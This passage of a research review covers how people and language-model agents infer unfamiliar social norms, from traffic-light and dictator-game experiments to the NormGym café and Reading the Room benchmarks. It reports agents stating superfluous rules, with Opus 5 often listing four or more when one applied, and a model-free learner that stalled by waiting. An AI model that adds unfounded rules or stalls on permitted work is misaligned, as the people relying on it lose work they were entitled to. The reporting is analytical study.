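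| Response across the five scenarios | When told what others do | When told what others disapprove of |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 20% | 19% |
| Never waits | 34% | 29% |
| Waits only above some share of others | 31% | 30% |
| Waits at some share but not at every higher one | 15% | 22% |

So compliance rises gradually in the group, while individuals either switch once or don't respond at all. This pattern is consistent with both thresholding and minimising expected cost. Because the only options are waiting and going, someone who minimises expected cost also switches at a single point, g/C, and if C varies from person to person, the group average will rise smoothly.

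The results do count against sampling. If people treated the share of others who comply as the probability of a norm, and made a new random draw in each scenario, about 41 percent of them would wait at some share but not at every higher one, and fewer than 2 percent would always wait or never wait. In fact, 15 percent showed the first pattern and 54 percent showed the second.

Changing the gain from a violation would help to distinguish thresholding from expected cost, because only an expected-cost agent would change the level of belief at which it complies. Gächter and colleagues changed the incentives in a further set of experiments with about 2,000 people. Compliance was 55 percent in the original task, and 61 percent when a violation also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10 percent risk of losing all earnings from the task made almost no difference, but a 90 percent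 risk raised compliance to 78 percent. A pure threshold agent complies whatever the temptation, so it wouldn't react to such changes. Expected cost doesn't explain everything either, because 22 percent of participants still broke the rule at a 90 percent risk, when a violation earned about 9 cents on average and waiting earned 35.

A more basic difficulty in applying equation 2 to these results is that the share of people who comply isn't the same thing as p. By Oldenburg and Tan's definition, a rule that at most a fifth of people follow is not in force, so breaking it should have no violation cost. Yet more than a quarter of participants followed such a rule. If p instead means the probability that the rule exists, the instructions had already settled that, so the behaviour of others shouldn't have mattered, but it did for about three in ten participants. Their choices make more sense if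 the violation cost itself depends on how many others comply, as in Bicchieri's account, where a norm binds people only if they expect enough others to follow it.

### Watching people jump the light

Imagining that others break a rule may affect people less than seeing them do it. Gächter and colleagues therefore had 7,312 people repeat the task alongside one to six other circles, which replayed the movements of earlier participants. When people repeated the task with nobody to watch, 77 percent waited, and watching only rule-followers made no significant difference. In groups of two or more, a single violator lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six circles broke the rule, 55 percent of people still waited.

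A Bayesian observer who expects high compliance would show the same asymmetry, because one violation then changes the odds far more than one act of compliance. But a ceiling effect could also explain it, since compliance was already high and had less room to rise than to fall. The effect of larger groups is also ambiguous. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules* (2025), a lone violator lowered compliance by 14 points, two out of two by 19 and six out of six by 22. Six violators are much stronger evidence than two, so a Bayesian's belief should have fallen much further. Perhaps it did, but compliance fell only slightly further because everyone who could be persuaded to break the rule had already been persuaded by two violators.

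Separate ratings from 490 people suggest that they took what others did as evidence of what others approved of, as well as copying it. On a scale from 1 (very socially inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate), their rating of a violation rose by about 0.7 after they watched six violators, and by 0.3 after one. Watching people follow the rule had no clear effect on the ratings. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise found that examples of violations trigger more violations.

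All of these participants saw the rule in writing, so the experiments don't show how people act on a rule they have had to infer. Compliance may also depend on who takes part. It was 60 percent among 103 students in a laboratory in Nottingham, but only 25 percent in an online study in 2021. The researchers distrust the online figure because many participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 percent remembered doing a similar task before. But even among those who didn't remember one, only 32 percent complied.

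### Which belief matters?

*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2007) compared what people expect others to do with what they expect others to approve of. It used the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. The experiment manipulated both expectations so that they sometimes conflicted. When they did, dictators' choices depended on what they expected other dictators to do, and their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect. This favours Oldenburg and Tan's definition of a norm, which depends on behaviour. The contrast is milder in the traffic-light results, where compliance rose with both kinds of belief but more steeply with beliefs about behaviour.

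Beliefs about approval can still influence giving when people see no evidence of what others do. In *Social Norms with Private Values*, d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020) gave dictators €10 and doubled whatever they passed on. The doubling makes it harder to say what is fair, because giving about €3 leaves the two players with roughly equal amounts, giving €5 splits the original money in half, and giving all €10 produces the largest total. Before choosing, participants saw a set of opinions about what a dictator ought to give. Those who saw opinions with a lower average gave less. Those who saw opinions with the same average but more disagreement gave the same amount on average, though their gifts varied more.

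If the violation cost is all-or-nothing, we would expect smaller gifts when the norm is unclear. Suppose giving less than the norm requires feels as bad as losing €8. A dictator who knows the norm is €5 will give €5. If the norm is equally likely to be €2 or €8, her best choice is to give €2. Her expected loss is then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = €6, compared with €8 if she gives either nothing or €8.

d'Adda and colleagues use a cost that grows with the distance from the norm. For a known norm N, the dictator chooses the gift x that minimises

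$$x + \frac{(N-x)^2}{2\lambda},$$

where λ (lambda, which they write as θ) is larger for people who care less about the norm. The best gift is N − λ, or zero if that is negative. If the dictator is unsure of N and averages this cost over her beliefs, the best gift is the average of N minus λ. With λ = 2, she gives €3 whether the norm is certainly €5 or equally likely to be €2 or €8. People can therefore weight violations by belief and still give as much when they are less sure of the norm, provided that small departures cost less than large ones.

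This calculation doesn't explain why the gifts varied more. d'Adda and colleagues suggest that when others disagree, people rely more on their own values, which differ. They also distinguish disagreement within a group from one person's doubt about what the norm is, and study only disagreement. A newcomer could know that the residents are evenly split, or know that they all agree but not what they agree on.

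The recipient's expectations may also matter. In one variant of the game, dictators who had decided how to divide $10 could pay $1 to leave, and the recipient would never learn that there had been a game. Some people will pay to leave, but they seldom do when leaving can't affect what the recipient expects. Guilt about disappointing someone would depend on those expectations, but a cost of breaking a sharing rule would not. In *Facing expectations*, many dictators were willing to give what their partner expected if that expectation was reasonable. Since people need some standard for what is reasonable, expectations may supplement a norm more than they replace it.

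### Convenient beliefs

The beliefs discussed so far came from evidence or from the experimenter, but people may also believe what suits them, especially when it is uncertain which norms apply (Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger 2019). In *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It* (2019), participants were first asked what most people in an earlier session had done, or what most of them had thought right. They then rolled a die in private and reported the result, so they could lie for money. Only some participants knew about the die when they answered the first questions. Compared with the others, they gave answers that made lying easier to justify, but they distorted only one of the two kinds of belief.

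Self-serving distortion makes sense if C is discomfort that falls as p falls, but not if C is a loss that occurs only when the rule is real. A convenient answer might also be an excuse offered to the experimenter rather than a belief. The later version of the study, *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply* (2023), represents people who follow norms conditionally with a "dual-self" model, which treats one person as two decision-makers with different aims.

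Avoiding honest information is harder to explain, since it would require discomfort that rises faster than p or starts only above a threshold, as calculated earlier. In *Words or deeds?*, Xiao and Bicchieri (2012) let dictators choose whether to find out what others did or what others thought right. Most looked when the information was free, but more than 80 percent wouldn't pay even a very small amount for it. Neither finding requires an aversion to knowing, because someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer has no reason to pay for it but may still look out of curiosity.

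Distortion is the more serious problem for equation 2, because the equation treats the belief p and the gain g as independent. Suppose the evidence in the orchard supports a probability of 0.6 for the rule, C is 2 and the apple is worth 1. The expected cost is 1.2, so the newcomer should leave the apple. If hunger leads it to settle on a probability of 0.4 instead, the expected cost falls to 0.8 and it eats. An observer who had seen the same evidence and assumed the newcomer's belief was 0.6 would conclude that C was below 1.67, mistaking wishful thinking for indifference to the rule. Tan and Ong's participants had no tray to return or paper to drop themselves, so they had no such reason to misjudge the norm.

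## Can language-model agents infer and follow unfamiliar rules?

The people at the traffic light had the rule in writing, and Tan and Ong's participants already knew the norms about trays and litter. A language model has also learned many social norms from its training text. In a language-model agent, the model reads a description of its situation at each step and writes what to do next. If such an agent queues politely, it may have inferred the local rule or may just be repeating what it has read. Two teams have therefore tested language-model agents on invented rules.

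### Two hundred steps in a café

In *NormGym*, the newcomer enters a café laid out as a grid. It has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms for it in four families, and one of the 50 is in force at a time:

- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. One allows everybody to leave only by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) limit how or when an agent moves, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
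- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) divide up shared things. Under one of them, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

Between five and nine scripted agents share the café with the newcomer. One of them ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations and the red crosses that follow. At every step, the newcomer writes its best guess at the norm and a confidence between 0 and 1. After 200 steps, it can no longer revise either. It then takes six tests, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, such as a library. To pass a test, it must finish both errands without any violations.

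### A penalty for the act or for the belief?

In the notation used so far, with ν* for the hidden norm, the newcomer's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\nu^*(h).$$

An agent gains 10 for each errand, loses 0.1 for each step and 5 for a collision, and loses λ (lambda) = 20 for breaking the norm. This penalty does not depend on what the agent believes, so a newcomer that has never suspected the norm still loses the full 20 by breaking it, and one that wrongly believes in some other norm loses nothing by breaking that. Under equation 2, the first newcomer would lose almost nothing and the second would lose p·C.

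Belief comes back in when the newcomer has to choose. It doesn't know ν*, so the best it can do is to average over the norms it considers possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_{\nu} p_\nu\,\nu(h).$$

This is equation 2 with a violation cost of 20 for every norm. So a newcomer that maximises its expected reward should weigh violations by belief, even though nobody built that weighting into its reward. Unlike the orchard, the café has only one norm in force, so the probabilities add up to 1 and the expected penalty can't exceed 20, however many candidate norms forbid a move. The costs of overlapping rules in the orchard could add up to much more.

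With these numbers, even a weak suspicion should change the newcomer's route. A ten-step detour costs 1, so the newcomer should take it once the chance that the direct route breaks the norm exceeds 5 percent. If complying meant giving up an errand worth 10, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

### How the models did

The table gives percentages. The first two columns of figures show how often each agent finished both errands without a violation. The last column shows how much of the task each agent finished in the familiar layout, whether or not it broke the norm.

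| Agent | Familiar layout | New layout | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Best model-free learner | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
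| Planner that knows the norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule rather than from being unable to follow it. Opus 5 did best on access norms (69.4 percent) and worst on allocation norms (30.3 percent), which can depend on who is acting and who is already sitting where.

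The human figure is less useful because Li and colleagues report only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had an independent 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 percent of the time. Li and colleagues say they wanted to check that people can solve the tasks, not to measure average ability, so the table doesn't show that people in general are better at this than Opus 5.

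The model-free learner had a million steps of practice for each norm, compared with 200 for the language models. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it finished 98.3 percent of the task in the familiar layout. With the penalties, it finished 16.0 percent and waited on more than half of its steps, and in a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing but wait. This resembles the newcomer in the orchard, which couldn't move because any step might break some rule.

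### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the belief each agent stated at every step, 70,000 beliefs in all. Thirty people checked a sample and agreed with about 70 percent of the grades. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and barely improved after that, even though these models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer was penalized, less after another agent was penalized, and almost never after other agents complied.

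A Bayesian observer would treat a red cross over a stranger as equally good evidence about the rule as a red cross over itself, because the same norm applies to everyone in the café. In a café with eight agents, the seven others together make seven times as many moves as the newcomer. Watching them carries no penalty, whereas each violation of its own carries a penalty of 20. Every move is either penalised or not, so an observer that knew the list of 50 norms could in principle identify the right one after about six well-chosen moves.

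In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol held from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group, even though other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty during that time. In this café, one such unpenalized move is enough to refute the rule. Even an observer who thought that nine in ten violations go unpunished, and who treated the moves as independent, should have divided the odds of the rule by about 80 million. The model dropped the rule only when its own next move brought a penalty, which showed that the true norm was something else.

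Part of the asymmetry may come from how the test presents the evidence. The prompts that Li and colleagues print include a text notice when the newcomer itself incurs a penalty, and its memory keeps up to five such events after they drop out of the ten-step record. Penalties on others appear only as a cross in the picture, for one step. A model that reads text better than pictures would show the same pattern even if it did not discount others' experience. This doesn't explain why the models learned so little from compliance, since the record does list the others' recent positions. But the models were at a disadvantage here too. A Bayesian learner's posterior retains what it learned from each move, while the newcomer could keep what it had learned from others' older moves only in one stated guess.

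Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It got much better at the exercises but improved less in the café. For example, its accuracy in judging whether another agent's move broke a norm rose from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, where guessing would give 50, but the model trained only on such judgments still never passed a test in the café. Training on judgments and actions together did best, raising the pass rate from zero to 13.7 percent. That rate is consistent with 7 passes in 51 episodes, and the rates for the two other kinds of training are consistent with 2 and 1, so the ranking among them is uncertain. After training, the models still hardly revised their beliefs when they saw what happened to others.

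### What is the confidence worth?

An agent that follows equation 2 needs reliable probabilities. The newcomers in the café stated a probability at every step and carried the last one into the tests, but Li and colleagues don't report whether these probabilities were accurate. They could check this with their existing data by measuring how often beliefs stated with a confidence of 0.9 were correct. They also don't report whether the models took longer detours when they were more confident, as the break-even figures above imply they should.

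A single confidence score would not be enough in any case. Suppose a newcomer is 60 percent sure that everybody must leave by the left door. The expected penalty for leaving by the bottom door depends a lot on whether the remaining 40 percent belongs to "never use the bottom door" or to some rule about queues, so the newcomer can't calculate it from the score alone.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues tested whether one of their agents would follow a norm more often if it stated its confidence in its beliefs about the norm and saw those scores in later prompts. It followed the norm 20.9 percent of the time with the scores and 20.0 percent without them. With only six norms and a standard error of about 15 points, that is no detectable difference. No part of the program used the scores to decide whether to comply, so the test doesn't show how properly weighting that decision by confidence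 would affect compliance.

### A debate with an entrance fee

In *Reading the Room*, three language-model agents discuss hard multiple-choice questions, and two of them know a hidden norm about writing that the third, a newcomer, does not. There are 48 norms. Some are ordinary instructions, such as "use exactly three paragraphs", and others involve invented words, such as writing "drendal" for "and". When the newcomer's last message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." Violations therefore deprive the newcomer, a small model, of reasoning that helps it a lot. It mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more over 50 questions.

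Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions and nothing else. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when a frontier model took its place. They then added what they call a normative module, a second model that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the others' transcripts and never states a rule.
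- Infer + Edit first writes down the rule and then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares messages that got an answer with messages that didn't.
- The theory-of-mind module also estimates what each of the others believes the norm to be, and how actively they demonstrate or enforce it.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61 percent of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, with 63 percent for Gemma 4 31B but 12 percent for GPT-5 Nano and 6 percent for Qwen3 8B. An agent that guesses the rule wrong gets every later message wrong too, but it can imitate others successfully without guessing the rule.

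I doubt that the memory-only agent's failure shows that memory is insufficient. Its instructions never mention that a norm might exist, and tell it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. The prompts for three of the modules state that there is a hidden rule or criterion, and the fourth asks for messages that match the transcripts. In Bayesian terms, the memory-only agent may have started with a probability near zero that somebody was refusing to answer because it had broken a rule, so even good evidence would have changed that probability little. A fairer comparison would give all the agents the same hint.

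Low scores can also reflect trouble carrying out a rule. Across the modules, agents included a required check mark 79 percent of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6 percent of the time. Counting words is hard for a language model even when it has the right rule, and *Reading the Room* has no condition like the one in *NormGym* where the agent is told the norm beforehand. But difficulty does not easily explain some differences. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when the norm required it, and with "zorbax" under 2 percent of the time. A learner that gave the two rules equal prior probability and observed equally consistent behaviour would have learned both at the same rate.

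### Copying the habits as well

Wynn and colleagues found that the modules that followed the norm most reliably also tended to copy the most habits that nobody enforced. Some of this copying is reasonable. A newcomer unsure whether the star or the lightning bolt gets an answer can include both with almost no effort. When the cost of being refused is high and the cost of complying is tiny, equation 2 implies that the newcomer should follow even improbable rules. The newcomer also had only two others to watch, which made it hard to tell a shared rule from a personal preference.

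This excuse fails when copying uses up a limited number of words. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that took the limit into account should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly all the modules and models, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents kept copying. Their evidence is indirect, since they infer this from the fact that the agents that had copied most before also declined most under the cap. The rules the modules wrote down are consistent with this conclusion. One module correctly noted that messages must contain a lightning bolt, but added a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". Children, by contrast, copy fewer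 pointless actions when copying has a downside.

A stronger model did better in a similar test. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had always followed and also gave all the other agents an unpunished habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. Because the model already handled these norms perfectly, the test provides little evidence about how habits affect harder cases.

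The language models also stated superfluous rules in the ordinary café. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when there was only one. Of all the rules it stated, 43 percent had no basis in the norm and another 29 percent merely repeated its instructions. The newcomer in the orchard also learned false rules, about nine however many real ones there were, but for a different reason. It applied Bayes' rule to the wrong likelihoods and never saw a sanction that could have corrected it. The language models saw sanctions but calculated no likelihoods, so better likelihoods could fix the newcomer's error without fixing theirs.

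It is also less clear that Opus 5's extra rules were mistakes in practice. With a penalty of 20, a cautious agent should avoid many things that are probably allowed, and an unnecessary detour doesn't count as a failure in *NormGym*. Opus 5 had the longest lists of rules and the highest score. But it was told to give its best hypothesis, not everything it suspected, so a reader can't tell from its stated beliefs whether the extra rules reflect caution or error.

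### Letting a language model propose and Bayes' rule decide

These faults suggest combining a language model with a Bayesian learner. The language model can propose plausible rules in any setting, so nobody would have to write the list that the learner needs. The learner would then use Bayes' rule to weigh those rules against everyone's behaviour and discard the bad ones efficiently, a task that language models do poorly. In such an agent, the rule about keeping six squares away would have done no harm, because the first few unpunished moves would have removed it.

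Nobody seems to have published such a learner for social norms by October 2026. The closest working system infers the rules of video games. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns from its own play and from a written message by an earlier player. It represents each theory T of the game as a short program, and updates by

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\; P(L \mid T)\; P(T),$$

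where E is its experience and L is the message. To calculate P(E | T), it runs the program and checks how often the observed events occur. For P(L | T), it describes the theory to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, asks for advice to a new player, and takes the probability that the model would write exactly this message. These probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio between theories matters. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about what the message implies, which directs the search towards promising theories. The prior P(T) is set by hand and favours games with few rules.

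Across ten games, a message from a human player cut the median number of attempts the agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines speed and success, the average gain was only 0.04. Messages written by other copies of the agent raised the score by 0.088, but by only 0.03 without the language model's suggestions for the search. On its own, the same language model solved none of the four levels in seven of the games and only one level in each of the other three, while the combined agent solved all ten games. Llama 3.1 70B is much weaker than the best models in *NormGym*, so the gap between the language model alone and the combined agent might be smaller today.

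In the orchard, the same method would let a newcomer learn from remarks such as "mind the old man's trees", which Oldenburg and Tan's agents can't use. The method would also need protection against bad advice. About 11 percent of the human messages that Colas and colleagues collected contained an error. In one game, a false warning kept the agent away from harmless blocks for its first three attempts, so it couldn't discover the error. If a resident is wrong about a rule 11 percent of the time, a single remark should multiply the odds of the rule by no more than about eight (0.89 divided by 0.11). But the probability a language model gives to an exact sentence can differ by a factor of thousands depending on whether the rule is assumed to hold.

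Letting the model guide the search also carries a subtler risk. In the formula Colas and colleagues print, the probability of moving from one theory to another depends only on which has the higher posterior. This is correct if the program is as likely to suggest the move in one direction as in the other. Suppose that theories A and B are equally probable, but the program suggests moving from B to A nine times as often as from A to B. The search will then spend 90 percent of its time on A instead of 50. Unless the program corrects for this, the language model's suggestions act as a second, hidden prior, which would distort every violation cost for an agent that multiplies p by C.

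A language model could take over three jobs in a learner of norms, but the evidence for them is uneven. Proposing candidate rules looks the most promising. Yu and Thompson used a language model to turn each pair's conversation and early choices in the parking game into five short programs, then scored the programs against the pair's later choices. The best-fitting programs averaged 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.56 for programs that trained people wrote for some of the pairs and 0.045 for random choice, though taking the best of five gives the language model an advantage. Yu and Thompson were analysing what people had agreed on rather than building a newcomer, and they kept only the best program instead of a probability for each. Still, the result suggests that language models can write norms in a form that a Bayesian learner could test.

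Asking the language model for priors is riskier, because its priors come from familiar norms and the local ones may be arbitrary. A low prior only slows the learner down, but the learner can't infer a rule that the model never mentions. If the model gave the orchard's ownership rule a probability of one in a million instead of 0.05, the newcomer would need 13 abstentions instead of five to become 95 percent sure of the rule, assuming a violation cost of 5.

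The third job is to judge whether an act breaks a rule that exists only in words, such as "don't be greedy with the apples". Mistakes here do more damage, because one apparent violation cancels the evidence from about three abstentions at the same assumed cost. If the judge mistook more than 26 percent of abstentions for violations, the newcomer would grow more certain that the rule didn't exist, even if everyone in the orchard followed it. The newcomer can allow for such errors if it knows how common they are. If a rule can be written as a program, it is safer to have the language model write the program once and let the program judge each act.

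*NormGym* would be a good place to try this. Its scripted agents already take any given norm into account when planning their routes, so a program could calculate the probability of each observed move under each rule that a language model proposed.
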